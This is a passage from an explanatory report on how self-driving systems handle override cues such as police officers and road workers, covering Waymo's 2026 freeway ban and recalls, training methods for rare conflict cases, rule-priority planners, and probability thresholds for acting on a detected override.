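The habitual cue was the open road beyond the patrol cars, and the override cue was how the police had positioned themselves. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles it could pass, which would be a recognition failure, or it may have identified a police operation but given more weight to making progress. The hesitation fits either explanation. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the software detected that the car might be in a construction zone, so it may not have applied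 on an ordinary stretch of freeway.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, effective 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into active construction zones. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson says the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures that followed the events of 18 May. The traffic break also contributed to the decision. The ban does not apply to city streets and will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems.

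Reports differ on some of these dates. The dates of 5 and 6 November come from Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), which relies on the DMV, and Potter also places the traffic break on Friday 6 November. KQED wrote on 17 November that both incidents had happened "last week", which would be several days later. KQED most likely gave the later date because the video of the traffic break spread that week. The three incidents on 9 November seem to be separate from those involving the three cars on Route 101, because the recall documents include them in addition to the incidents up to 6 November.

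By 17 November, Waymo had paused freeway driving nationwide. The pause affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Two days later Waymo filed the closed-lane recall and another over officers directing traffic. The only cause Claims Journal quotes for the closed-lane problem is "unusual circumstances", so these incidents can't be sorted into recognition and precedence failures. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

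### How this fits with Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars also seem to be much safer than human drivers overall. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) covers the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rivers also mentions Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

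Both things can be true because encounters with temporary traffic control make up a small part of driving. The following numbers show injury crashes over the same distance. They are invented, apart from the overall reduction of 82%.

| | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99 | 13 |
| Temporary traffic control | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |

The driverless cars in this example have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but five times as many around temporary traffic control. Similarly, a system at the example junction could be right in 99% of crossings and still be wrong every time an officer contradicted the light.

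The school-bus and closed-lane failures probably haven't affected the crash figures. Driving past a stopped school bus is illegal and dangerous, but it counts as an injury crash only if somebody gets hurt. The failures are also rare relative to the distance driven. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. At that rate they drove roughly 14 million miles between the first and last of the 12 citations, or 1.2 million miles per citation. The true number of violations was probably higher, because police don't see every one.

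Waymo's recall over officers directing traffic followed a collision. The company reports no collisions from the 12 cited school-bus violations and 11 closed-lane incidents, but 23 events without a collision are weak evidence that such failures are harmless. The calculation behind the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of about 12% on the share of such events that end in a collision. The uncertainty is greater still, because several incidents happened on the same day and may have had the same cause.

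Comparing how often driverless cars and people fail each time they meet an override would be more informative, since people fail too. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus, one of them right behind the Waymo car. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to turn a count of violations into a failure rate.

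### Finding a path through a work zone

Public research shows in more detail where such errors can arise, although it tests systems other than Waymo's. The study by Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026, used photographs of real work zones from 16 US cities. For each photograph, the system received the image and the start of the path a human driver had taken, and had to predict the rest.

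One part of their system proposes 120 possible paths from the shape of the scene, and another part ranks them. In 87% of the 2,306 test cases, at least one proposed path was within an average of 10 pixels of the driver's actual path. But the system often ranked a different path first. To measure how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues split the error:

error of the chosen path = error of the best available path + extra error from choosing another one.

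The extra error made up 53% of the total, so choosing a path contributed more error than generating one.

The ranking went wrong partly because it relied on geometry without interpreting the cones and signs. A path that smoothly continues the car's recent motion can score well on geometry and still lead towards the closed side. Recent motion is a particularly poor guide in work zones. In more than 90% of cases with a turn, the driver's path did not clearly leave its earlier course until the last third of the predicted stretch. The driving model that Cercola and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, since its recent speed influenced its plans far more than the camera images did.

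Liu and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to output which side of the road the work zone was on and then draw a path. When the model gave a side, it was correct 92.7% of the time, but 2.25% of its paths ended on the hazardous side. They interpret this as evidence that describing a hazard and avoiding it are separate abilities.

That would make some of these errors precedence failures, but how many can't be determined from the two percentages. When the model named a side, it was wrong 7.3% of the time, which is more than enough to account for every path that ended in the wrong place. Separating the two kinds of error would require counting bad paths only among the cases where the model named the side correctly.

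The full system uses the vision-language model's path to help rank the 120 candidates. It then checks whether the chosen path enters a closed area, crosses a line of cones or ends on the hazardous side. If so, the system looks for a similar path that passes the checks. Compared with ranking by geometry alone, this reduced the average error by 8.3% and violations of the strictest checks by 37%. The study leaves out speed and timing, so it can't show whether a car would slow down early enough.

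### Reading traffic gestures

Vision-language models have also done badly at reading traffic gestures. In results that Bossen published in April 2025, models with no special training on gestures had F1 scores of 0.39 at best. The models also had to describe in words what the person was doing, and the average similarity between their descriptions and the reference descriptions stayed below 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, from February 2026, repeats Bossen's F1 scores, and today's models may do better.

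A particular difficulty was telling whether a gesture was meant for the car with the camera. Officers usually make this clear to a human driver by facing the vehicle and blowing a whistle or calling out. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* therefore proposes giving cars microphones as well as cameras. This is plausible, but the gesture experiments included no sound, so they don't show how much microphones would help.

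Driverless cars also have few examples to learn from. Bossen cites a finding that pedestrians communicate explicitly with drivers in only 2.7% of road crossings, and most of those signals carry no official authority. *When Stopping Fails*, a survey of incidents from June 2026, likewise attributes some of the difficulty to how rarely people directing traffic appear in training data.

A car that can't interpret a gesture can stop, which is the standard fallback when the software is uncertain. The survey lists several cases in which stopping caused harm. In one, a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car out of the way.

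## Can training produce overrides that depend on context?

Training can teach a system to follow an override cue while it is in force and the habitual cue otherwise, at least for overrides that appear in its training data. There is much less evidence that this extends to overrides absent from that data. Many of the methods come from research on spurious cues, which a system should always ignore, so their success there only partly carries over to overrides.

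### Giving conflict cases more weight

The simplest remedy is to *rebalance* the data so that each rare case counts for more. Suppose the 100 conflict cases at the example junction together count as much in training as the 9,900 ordinary crossings. At the start, the conflict cases push the light's weight down as hard as the ordinary crossings push it up, so the average push on it falls from 0.49 to 0. The average push on the officer's weight rises from 0.005 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

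With the data balanced in this way, the logistic regression model needs two steps, rather than about 640, to favour the right action in every crossing. After ten steps it gives the right action a probability of 63% in ordinary crossings and 76% in conflict cases. Weight penalties also stop being an obstacle, because no penalty, however strong, can make the light's weight exceed the officer's.

The drawback is that the model now behaves as if officers were directing traffic at half of all crossings. Suppose it mistakes a bystander for an officer in 2% of ordinary crossings. Then only 100 of every 298 apparent officers who contradict the light are real, but the new weights lead the model to put the chance at 98%, so it can override the light when it shouldn't. Dividing the model's odds that an officer is present by 99 after training restores the true frequencies.

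The weights don't have to be fixed in advance. In *group-robust training*, the developer sorts the examples into groups, such as "green light, officer signals stop", and training minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced an algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that gives each group a weight and raises that weight faster when the group's loss is larger. Groups on which the model performs poorly therefore gain influence during training.

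Sagawa and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The first was telling land birds from water birds when the background usually matched the bird. The second was identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, where very few of the blond people were men. The third was judging how two sentences relate, where words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group in each task, and the last column shows a later method, last-layer retraining.

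| Task | Ordinary training | Fixed reweighting | Group-robust training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 74.7% |

Group-robust training lowered average accuracy by between 1 and 4 percentage points. With standard settings, it left the worst group's accuracy on hair colour at 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. The networks were large enough to memorise nearly every training example, including the rare ones, so there were almost no errors left for the new weights to act on. To get the results in the table, the researchers had to prevent memorisation by stopping training early or using a much stronger weight penalty.

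On the bird task, that penalty lowered the worst group's accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% under ordinary training, but raised it from 76.9% to 84.6% under group-robust training. This may be because, as in the junction model, a penalty makes the network give up whichever cue contributes least to the training objective, and the weighting of the examples determines which cue that is.

These tasks are easier than an override in one respect, because the bird always decides the answer and a network can succeed by ignoring the background in every group. At the junction, a network needs the light to answer correctly in the groups without an officer. Group-robust training could still apply there, since a system that ignored the light would do badly on those groups. But the published gains don't show that a network learned to switch between two useful cues.

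### Retraining only the last layer

A network that follows the habitual cue may still have learned the conflicting one. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on images in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

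They therefore kept the network and replaced only its last layer, which adds up the features the earlier layers extract. They trained the new layer on a small set in which every group was equally common. This took minutes and needed group labels only for the small set. The method's results matched those of group-robust training fairly closely.

Retraining the last layer can't recover a cue that the network never learned. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, retraining the last layer did not fully recover the vehicle cue. It worked much better when the two disagreed in 1% of the images. By analogy, a car may need to have already encountered a few officers for retraining to help.

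A new last layer can produce a switching model only if an earlier layer already combines the officer with the light. Otherwise, it can only give the officer more weight, which produces an outweighing model.

Later studies found limits to last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it can improve results for the groups where the model performs worst, but leaves the model susceptible to spurious cues. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why it sometimes helps even when nobody has balanced the new data by group. They found that it helped only if the new data were better balanced than the original training set.

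Some versions of the method achieve this balance without group labels, so nobody has to mark which crossings had an officer. One that Hill and colleagues examined gives each example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model gave to the correct answer and γ is a constant the developer chooses. It also adjusts for how common each answer is, but this makes no difference at the junction. A model that follows the light with 99% confidence has p = 0.99 in ordinary crossings and p = 0.01 in conflict cases. Setting γ to about 4.7 then gives the 100 conflict cases half of the total weight. But an ordinary crossing recorded with the wrong action would get as much weight as a conflict case.

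Choosing such settings is difficult when conflict cases are scarce. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately kept the rare groups small in both the training data and the data they used to choose settings, which made the choice unreliable. If a developer sets aside a tenth of the junction data to choose settings, that tenth will contain about ten conflict cases, so a single error will change conflict accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

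Good accuracy on the worst group does not show that the earlier layers have stopped representing the spurious cue, as *BiasFlow* (2026) points out. This is not a defect in an override, because the network has to keep representing the light. The result in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) matters more. The paper studies models that give a set of possible answers, which should contain the right one at a stated rate. At the junction, a set containing both "stop" and "go" would be a reason to wait.

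With one confidence threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's prediction sets contained the right answer for 89% of all images but only 51% of images in the worst group. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of this gap under every training method tested. However, a car that used a separate threshold for crossings with an officer would first have to detect the officer.

None of these methods helps a system much with an override cue that was absent from training. In the junction model, a cue that never appears keeps a weight of zero, so the model will not stop for a road worker holding up a stop paddle, however much weight it gives to police officers. A large network might do better if it represents the worker and the officer similarly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network retrained on randomly mixed backgrounds also did better on objects placed in front of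 paintings. This shows transfer to a new kind of background that the network should ignore, but it doesn't test whether the network would obey a new override cue.

### Pairs that differ only in the override cue

Rebalancing can also teach the wrong override cue. If every officer in the training data stands next to a parked police car, a network could learn to do the opposite of what the light indicates whenever it detects a police car, and this rule would be right in every conflict case. When conflict cases get half the weight, that rule gets an initial push of 0.25, the same as the officer's signal gets.

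*Paired examples* remove this ambiguity. Both scenes in a pair have the same green light, police car and officer, but the officer signals stop in only one. The correct action differs between the scenes, so it can't depend on the police car alone. In the junction calculation, the two scenes push the police-car rule equally in opposite directions, so its initial push is 0, while the officer's signal keeps its push of 0.25. Other pairs could change only the direction the officer faces, to teach the system which gestures are meant for it.

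Real scenes rarely come in such pairs, so a developer has to stage or generate them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates images that change the spurious cue and keep the rest nearly the same. It also gives three reasons for preferring this to group-based methods: group labels are hard to obtain, giving a few examples extra weight doesn't make them more varied, and having several spurious cues makes the groups even smaller. The last problem also arises in driving, since officers, road workers, cones and school buses would each need their own groups.

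Delzer and Bender compared this method with group-robust training, last-layer retraining and two other methods, using little data and very strong spurious cues. This method improved generalisation most consistently, but Bender had helped develop it, so a comparison by other researchers would be stronger evidence. The models were again trained to stop relying on a cue. To train an override, the generator would have to add or remove the officer's signal and pair the new scene with a different correct action.

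The technique also depends on someone knowing which cues to vary. A pair that differs only in a police gesture teaches nothing directly about a paddle. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that researchers have only recently begun to study problems such as several spurious cues occurring at once and groups that don't match the real divisions in the data. Whether the developer uses pairs or weights, the conflict cases have to stay in the data because later fine-tuning can undo the gain, as Park and colleagues found with textures.

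### Telling the system which source to trust

A developer can write an override for a language model as an instruction. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, and asked where Paris is. They also instructed the models either to ignore the statement or to rely only on it. The correct answer was "France" in the first case and "England" in the second. They trained the models on pairs of examples that differed only in this instruction and the answer.

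A pair counted as correct only if the model got both answers right. A model that always followed the statement, or always answered from memory, would therefore score 0%. After fine-tuning, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 scored between 85% and 95%. Llama scored about 88% with ten examples in the prompt and no further training.

The skill weakened when the task changed. On questions that required an extra step of reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama model did slightly worse and the model with ten examples did much worse. Both had serious trouble with arithmetic, where the statement might redefine a number in the middle of a calculation. The models did better when they could copy the answer directly from the statement.

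Minder and colleagues also changed the form of the signal, which is close to testing an unfamiliar override cue. They trained some models with a sentence, such as an instruction to ignore the context, and others with a line that set a "context weight" of 0 or 1. Models trained with the numbers also followed the sentences well, but models trained with the sentences did poorly with the numbers. This is probably because the original model could already follow written instructions, whereas the numbers had no meaning for it before training. A new override cue may therefore work if the system can already interpret it, even if it has never used that cue as an override.

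The researchers then looked for the switch inside Llama. The instruction took effect in layers 12 to 16 of the network, and later layers retrieved the answer from memory or from the statement. They found a single direction in the model's internal state at layer 16 that encoded the choice. If h is the state and u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the intervention

h_new = h − (u·h)u + c·u

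removes whatever the state contains along u and puts the value c in its place. Setting c to 6 made the model follow the statement, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. With no instruction in the prompt, this got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% for the same model with the instruction. The same direction also worked on the version of Llama that had not been fine-tuned on the task, where it got 73% right.

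This resembles the switching model, where c corresponds to π, the probability that the override is in force. In Vankadaru and DuTell's picture tests, by contrast, the models seemed to weigh the image against the expectation. The difference may come from the task, since Minder and colleagues stated explicitly which source to use.

The main weakness of this approach is that somebody outside the model has to decide which source the model should trust. A self-driving car gets no such instruction at a junction and has to infer from the scene that the officer is in charge. Minder and colleagues leave it to future work to have the model make that choice itself.

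### Rewarding compliance with written rules

A written rule can supply the missing decision because it specifies when an override applies and what the system should do. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) turned parts of the UK Highway Code into a training reward. Their model takes a camera image, readings such as the car's speed, and a navigation instruction, and outputs throttle and steering.

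The model first learned to imitate an automated driver in a simulator. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it tried four slightly different actions for each scene. A simple model of the car's motion predicted where each action would lead, and a program checked the result against three rules. These covered speed, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Each rule that applied scored +1 if the action satisfied it and −1 if not. The reward was

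average score of the applicable rules + 0.05 × share satisfied − squared distance from the imitated driver's action.

The best of three training methods raised the overall pass rate on about 3,600 test images from 92.9% to 97.6%. The scores for individual rules, which range from −1 (always violated) to 1 (always satisfied), are more informative.

| Rule | After imitation | After the rule reward |
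|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Imitation alone can't teach an override that the demonstrator ignores. After imitation, the model failed every time it had to give way, despite a pass rate of 92.9%. Training with the reward eliminated these failures and raised compliance with the speed rule on icy roads from 43.6% to 100%. Dagda and colleagues trace that failure to the demonstrations, which did not always obey the rules.

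Part of the improvement came from more frequent braking. When driving straight, the best model braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for models trained by the other two methods. The giving-way rule requires only that the car begin to slow down, so a car that brakes readily will do well on it. The best model's average throttle error against the imitated driver also fell from 47% to 19%, so it wasn't simply braking everywhere. But the study includes no rate of needless braking, which would be equivalent to a false-override rate.

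The same program gave the reward during training and scored the test. It relied on another vision-language model to describe each scene, so if that model missed a pedestrian, neither the training nor the test would reveal the mistake. The test also used recorded images, so the car's actions had no effect on what happened next.

Dagda and colleagues removed one rule from the reward at a time to see what each contributed. When they removed the giving-way rule, violations of it rose from 0% to 6.1%. They conclude that each rule mainly produces the behaviour it describes, which would mean that training on the other rules does little to prevent violations of a missing one. The figures are hard to interpret, because violations of the giving-way rule also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and to 4.4% without the distance rule, even though the giving-way rule was still in the reward.

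The percentages also seem to include scenes where the rule didn't apply. A score of 0.80 for following distance means a violation in about 10% of the scenes where that rule applies, but the comparison gives 5.9%. The 6.1% for giving way could therefore mean violations in a small share of the scenes where the car had to give way, or in most of them. With only three rules, the study also can't establish whether the model would obey a fourth.

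### A priority order outside the network

Developers can keep rules outside a network and use them to choose between possible actions, instead of rewarding the network for following them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, which the company nuTonomy used in its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 meaning full compliance. A *rulebook* ranks the rules by priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which x does better.

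Three rules are enough for the junction, in order of priority: obey an officer who is in charge, obey the light, and avoid delay. The table shows how badly each action violates each rule, in the same order.

| Situation | Go | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, no officer | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Go |
| Red, no officer | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Stop |
| Green, officer signals stop | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Stop |
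| Red, officer waves traffic on | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | Go |

The car compares the two actions' first numbers and moves on to the next only if they are equal, so the light can never outweigh the officer, however clear it is. When no officer is in charge, neither action violates the first rule, so the car follows the light again without a separate rule to end the override.

Changing the order changes the behaviour without retraining. In one test, Censi and colleagues gave the car's planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared ahead, too close to avoid. When all collisions counted equally, the planned path swerved into the opposite lane, where the car would have more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane. Waymo's remedy for the school-bus problem was a change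 of this general kind.

A strictly ordered rulebook works badly when the car is unsure whether an officer is in charge. If there were a 0.1% chance that a distant figure was an officer signalling stop, the car would stop at a green light, because only going could break the top rule. In practice, the developer needs to set a probability below which the car treats the officer as absent. With the penalties in the earlier switching example, that threshold would be about 9%.

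The approach also takes a lot of work. NuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They also show that adding a rule is sure to preserve existing preferences only if the new rule ranks below all the others. An override rule has to rank near the top, so adding one for each new kind of authority could change decisions the developer had already tested.

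Even so, a rulebook offers the clearest way to handle an override that never appeared in training. An engineer can write a rule for a road worker's paddle without collecting examples of cars obeying one, and the rule will take precedence from the first encounter. The car still has to recognise the paddle, which usually requires training a detector.

### Learning traffic signs from rule-following planners

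The largest test of rule-following, *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, September 2026), combines several of these approaches. It contains simulated tests for 34 traffic signs, grouped into 29 types of scenario. Of the 29,000 scenarios, 5,800 are for testing. The road layouts come from real maps of Moscow, and no map appears in both training and testing.

In many scenarios, the sign conflicts with what the planner (the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path and speed) would otherwise do. In tests of one-way streets and banned turns, the forbidden route is the shorter one. In tests of yielding, a line of cars on the main road starts moving just as the test car arrives. A planner passes only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination, so a car that simply stops gets no credit.

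Eight standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the time. The usual measures did not show how rarely they passed. CaRL, which had the lowest pass rate, reached its destination in 73.7% of runs, more often than any other standard planner.

Smirnova and colleagues then gave each planner explicit constraints for the upcoming sign, such as braking before a stop line, without changing the planner. CaRL's pass rate rose from 2.9% to 80.0%, and the other planners reached between 64% and 77%. This strongly supports using rules outside the network, although the constraints drew directly on the rule that each scenario tested.

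The researchers also used the rule-following planners to produce training data for PlanT-2, a planner that had learned by imitation. They ran all eight on each training scenario, kept up to two of the best successful drives from each, and fine-tuned PlanT-2 on the resulting 36,828 drives. They added an input for nearby signs and another that records the sign currently in force, so that a restriction still applies after the car has passed the sign. They also gave extra weight to the moments when a sign mattered, a form of rebalancing.

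To check that the fine-tuned planner was using the signs, the researchers repeated 580 of the test scenarios with the signs' identities removed, so the planner could detect that an object was there but could not tell which sign it was.

| Scenarios | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, 580 scenarios | Same 580, sign identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 5.8% | 57.2% | 55.5% | 12.6% |
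| Speed | 29.8% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 17.5% |
| Obstacles | 0.7% | 90.8% | 83.8% | 5.6% |
| Routing | 1.1% | 58.4% | 65.6% | 23.4% |
| All | 5.9% | 72.3% | 72.8% | 15.4% |

The drop from 72.8% to 15.4% when the signs' identities were hidden is good evidence that the planner was responding to the signs. If it had only become a better or more cautious driver, hiding them would have made little difference. Pedestrian crossings were the one exception. The planner obeyed the rule there in every run, with or without the sign's identity, because it could get the same information from the road markings and the pedestrians.

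In most of the remaining failures, the planner obeyed the sign but didn't reach its destination. This happened in 24.7% of the 5,800 test runs, while the planner violated the sign in only 3.4%. The violations were concentrated at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, where the right action also depends on what other people are doing.

The benchmark gives the planners each sign as a label, so it tests precedence but not recognition. Most scenarios involve a single rule, and the researchers left out signs that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles. The test scenarios use the same 29 sign types as the training scenarios, on different maps. The planner generalised to new roads, but the benchmark doesn't show what it would do at a sign it had never been trained on.

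### How a permanent sign differs from an officer

A no-entry sign, like an override, can forbid the route a planner would normally take, but it applies to everyone who approaches it, stays in one place, and can appear on a map. Drivers rarely have to check whether it is genuine. Another sign often marks where a restriction ends, as three of the 34 signs in TrafficSignBench do. An officer, by contrast, may arrive without notice, address only some of the drivers, and leave without signaling that the override is over.

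The record of the sign in force could also keep an officer's instruction available to the car after the officer's arms have come down. The car can clear a sign from the record at a known place, but it would have to judge from the scene when to clear an officer's instruction.

Training on permanent signs could make some overrides harder. Each successful drive in the fine-tuning data obeys the sign it was meant to test, so obeying signs becomes a habit. If an officer directs traffic past a no-entry sign to get it around a collision, the sign is the habitual cue and the officer is the override cue. TrafficSignBench contains no such scenarios. Adding them would be fairly easy in a simulator, and planners whose constraints rank the officer above the sign could supply the training drives.

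## How can a system tell whether an override is genuine and when it has ended?

A system can rarely be certain that an override is genuine or that it has ended, so it has to estimate the probability that one is in force and compare how harmful each possible mistake would be. Because overrides are rare, even an accurate detector will often be wrong when it reports one.

### Why an accurate detector is often wrong

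Suppose a detector catches 99% of the officers who contradict the light and gives a false report in 1% of other crossings. At the example junction, 100 of every 10,000 crossings include such an officer. The detector catches 99 of them but also gives 99 false reports in the other 9,900 crossings, so only half of its reports are correct.

If officers appear in 1 crossing in 10,000, a million crossings produce 99 correct detections and 9,999 false ones, and the detector is right about 1% of the time. The general rule is

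odds after a detection = odds before × (detection rate / misfire rate).

The last factor here is 99, which is just enough to turn odds of 1 to 99 into even odds.

At the example junction, a system that always obeyed this detector would make 99 false overrides and miss one officer, for a total of 100 errors. A system that ignored officers altogether would make the same number. People have the same problem when they too often think they have found one of Meehl's "broken legs", rare facts that justify overriding a statistical prediction.

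Further evidence helps if its errors are independent of the detector's. A second video frame often adds little, because a pedestrian hailing a taxi has a raised hand in that frame too. A patrol car with flashing lights is more useful. Suppose one is nearby in 60% of crossings with an officer directing traffic and in 1% of other crossings. Seeing it multiplies the odds that an officer is directing traffic by 60. Where officers appear in 1 crossing in 10,000, this raises the probability after a detection from 1% to about 37%. The true figure would probably be lower, because officers at the roadside also gesture to each other, so the detector may misfire more often near patrol cars.

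### Why going needs stronger evidence than stopping

Counting errors treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that wrongly driving on is 100 times as costly as a needless stop, and let q be the probability that an officer's stop signal at a green light is genuine. Driving on has an expected cost of 100q, and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − q. Stopping is the better choice if

100q > 1 − q, so q > 1/101, or about 1%.

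At a red light with somebody waving the car on, the costs are the other way round. Waiting costs 1 if the wave is genuine, and going costs 100 if it isn't. Going is the better choice only if

q > 100 × (1 − q), so q > 100/101, or about 99%.

Both results follow from the principle of going only when that is at least 99% likely to be right. A stop signal at a green light therefore needs to create only a little doubt, while a wave at a red light has to remove nearly all of it.

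The next table applies these costs to the detector described above, with an officer contradicting the light in 1 crossing in 100.

| | Total cost if the car ignores officers | Total cost if it obeys every detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 green lights, possible stop signal | 10,000 | 199 |
| 10,000 red lights, possible wave | 100 | 9,901 |

Following the detector reduces harm at green lights by a factor of 50 and increases it at red lights by a factor of 99, although the detector is equally accurate at both. A single confidence threshold for "officer detected" will therefore work badly in one of the two cases.

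For a single detection to justify driving through a red light, the detector would have to misfire at no more than about 1 ordinary red light in 10,000. But a car at a red light is standing still and usually has time to collect more evidence, for example by asking a remote worker. If the worker is right 95% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the detector, a "yes" raises the probability that the override is genuine from 50% to 95%, which is still not enough. The car can also check for cross traffic. If the junction is clearly empty, wrongly going might be only ten times as bad as waiting needlessly, and the threshold drops to 91%.

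The detector is also useful when it does not fire. Without one, at every green light at the example junction there would be a 1% chance that an officer was telling the car to stop, which is about the level at which stopping becomes worthwhile. If a working detector with a clear view detects no officer, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000 and the car can drive on.

### The cost of needless stops

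A low threshold for stopping produces many needless stops. If a car passes 200 green lights a day and its detector misfires at 1% of them, it stops needlessly about twice a day. A fleet the size of Waymo's, with 4,488 vehicles, would make roughly 9,000 needless stops a day.

Such stops can do harm. *When Stopping Fails* describes reports from San Francisco's transport agency that robotaxis repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time on narrow streets in the city's North Beach neighbourhood and could not clear the road. The survey also lists an account, given at a 2024 hearing, of a driverless car that blocked emergency vehicles on their way to a mass shooting. It does not attribute these stops to mistaken overrides, but a car that stops because it wrongly detects an officer would block the road in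 the same way.

The standard fallback of stopping when uncertain relies on other road users being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle, but an ambulance behind the car may not be able to. If the ambulance makes a needless stop ten times as harmful, the threshold for stopping rises from 1% to 9%. If a needless stop is as harmful as wrongly driving on, it rises to 50%.

This is a good objection to a fixed rule of stopping whenever in doubt. It is a weaker objection to having different thresholds for stopping and going, because those thresholds already take into account the harm a needless stop can do. It does mean the car has to estimate that harm from the scene, including what is behind it. The harm also depends on how long the car stays stopped, since slowing down for a second look does much less harm than waiting until somebody comes to move the car.

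### Who may override, and for whom

A gesture can be perfectly clear and still not be a valid override for the car that sees it. The person may have no authority, or the signal may be for somebody else. The probability that an override applies is therefore a product:

P(applies) = P(signal read correctly) × P(person has authority) × P(signal is for this car),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

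Multiplying values of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.68, which is easily high enough to justify stopping at a green light but far too low to justify driving through a red one. For the product to reach 0.99, three equal factors would each have to be about 0.997. A car could read gestures almost perfectly and still have to wait at a red light because it can't tell which driver the officer is waving to.

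Authority is difficult to judge partly because many kinds of people have it. First responders, road workers and traffic guards may take control of traffic, and *When Stopping Fails* notes that human drivers recognise them from uniforms, gestures, flashing lights, barricades and temporary signs. A detector that recognises only police uniforms would reject a legitimate road worker, but if it accepted any reflective jacket, it would treat a passing cyclist as having authority. Someone may also fake a signal by copying whichever signs of authority the system relies on.

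Authority matters less when a signal calls for caution. A bystander who runs into the road waving both arms has no authority to override a green light, but may have seen a child lying in the road. The driver should slow down or stop because the gesture is evidence of danger, whoever makes it. If the same bystander waves a car through a red light, the driver has no comparable reason to go, because the danger comes from other traffic that the bystander doesn't control.

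Hogan points out that drivers also wave each other ahead at stop signs and improvise an order when the traffic lights are out. A driver who waves somebody ahead is giving up their own turn, so the wave helps predict what that driver will do, but not whether a third driver will stop.

Even a valid override covers only some of the rules. An officer who waves a car through a red light overrides the light, but the car must still brake for a pedestrian who steps out. Hogan raises a harder case, in which the police direct a robotaxi onto a detour that leads to a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. A better estimate of whether the officer is genuine wouldn't resolve this conflict. The developer has to decide in advance whether the police direction or the freeway restriction takes priority, or provide a way for the car to stop somewhere safe and ask for help.

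Software that answers requests needs similar limits. Suppose a shop's chatbot must never offer discounts, but the manager authorises 10% off one order because its delivery is late. The permission is genuine but covers only that order, so the chatbot should still refuse a discount to another customer who mentions it. It should also refuse a customer who claims that the manager has agreed, at least until it can check. This permission resembles the wave at the red light, because waiting for confirmation does little harm, whereas a wrongly granted discount may be hard to take back.

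### The recall over manual traffic control

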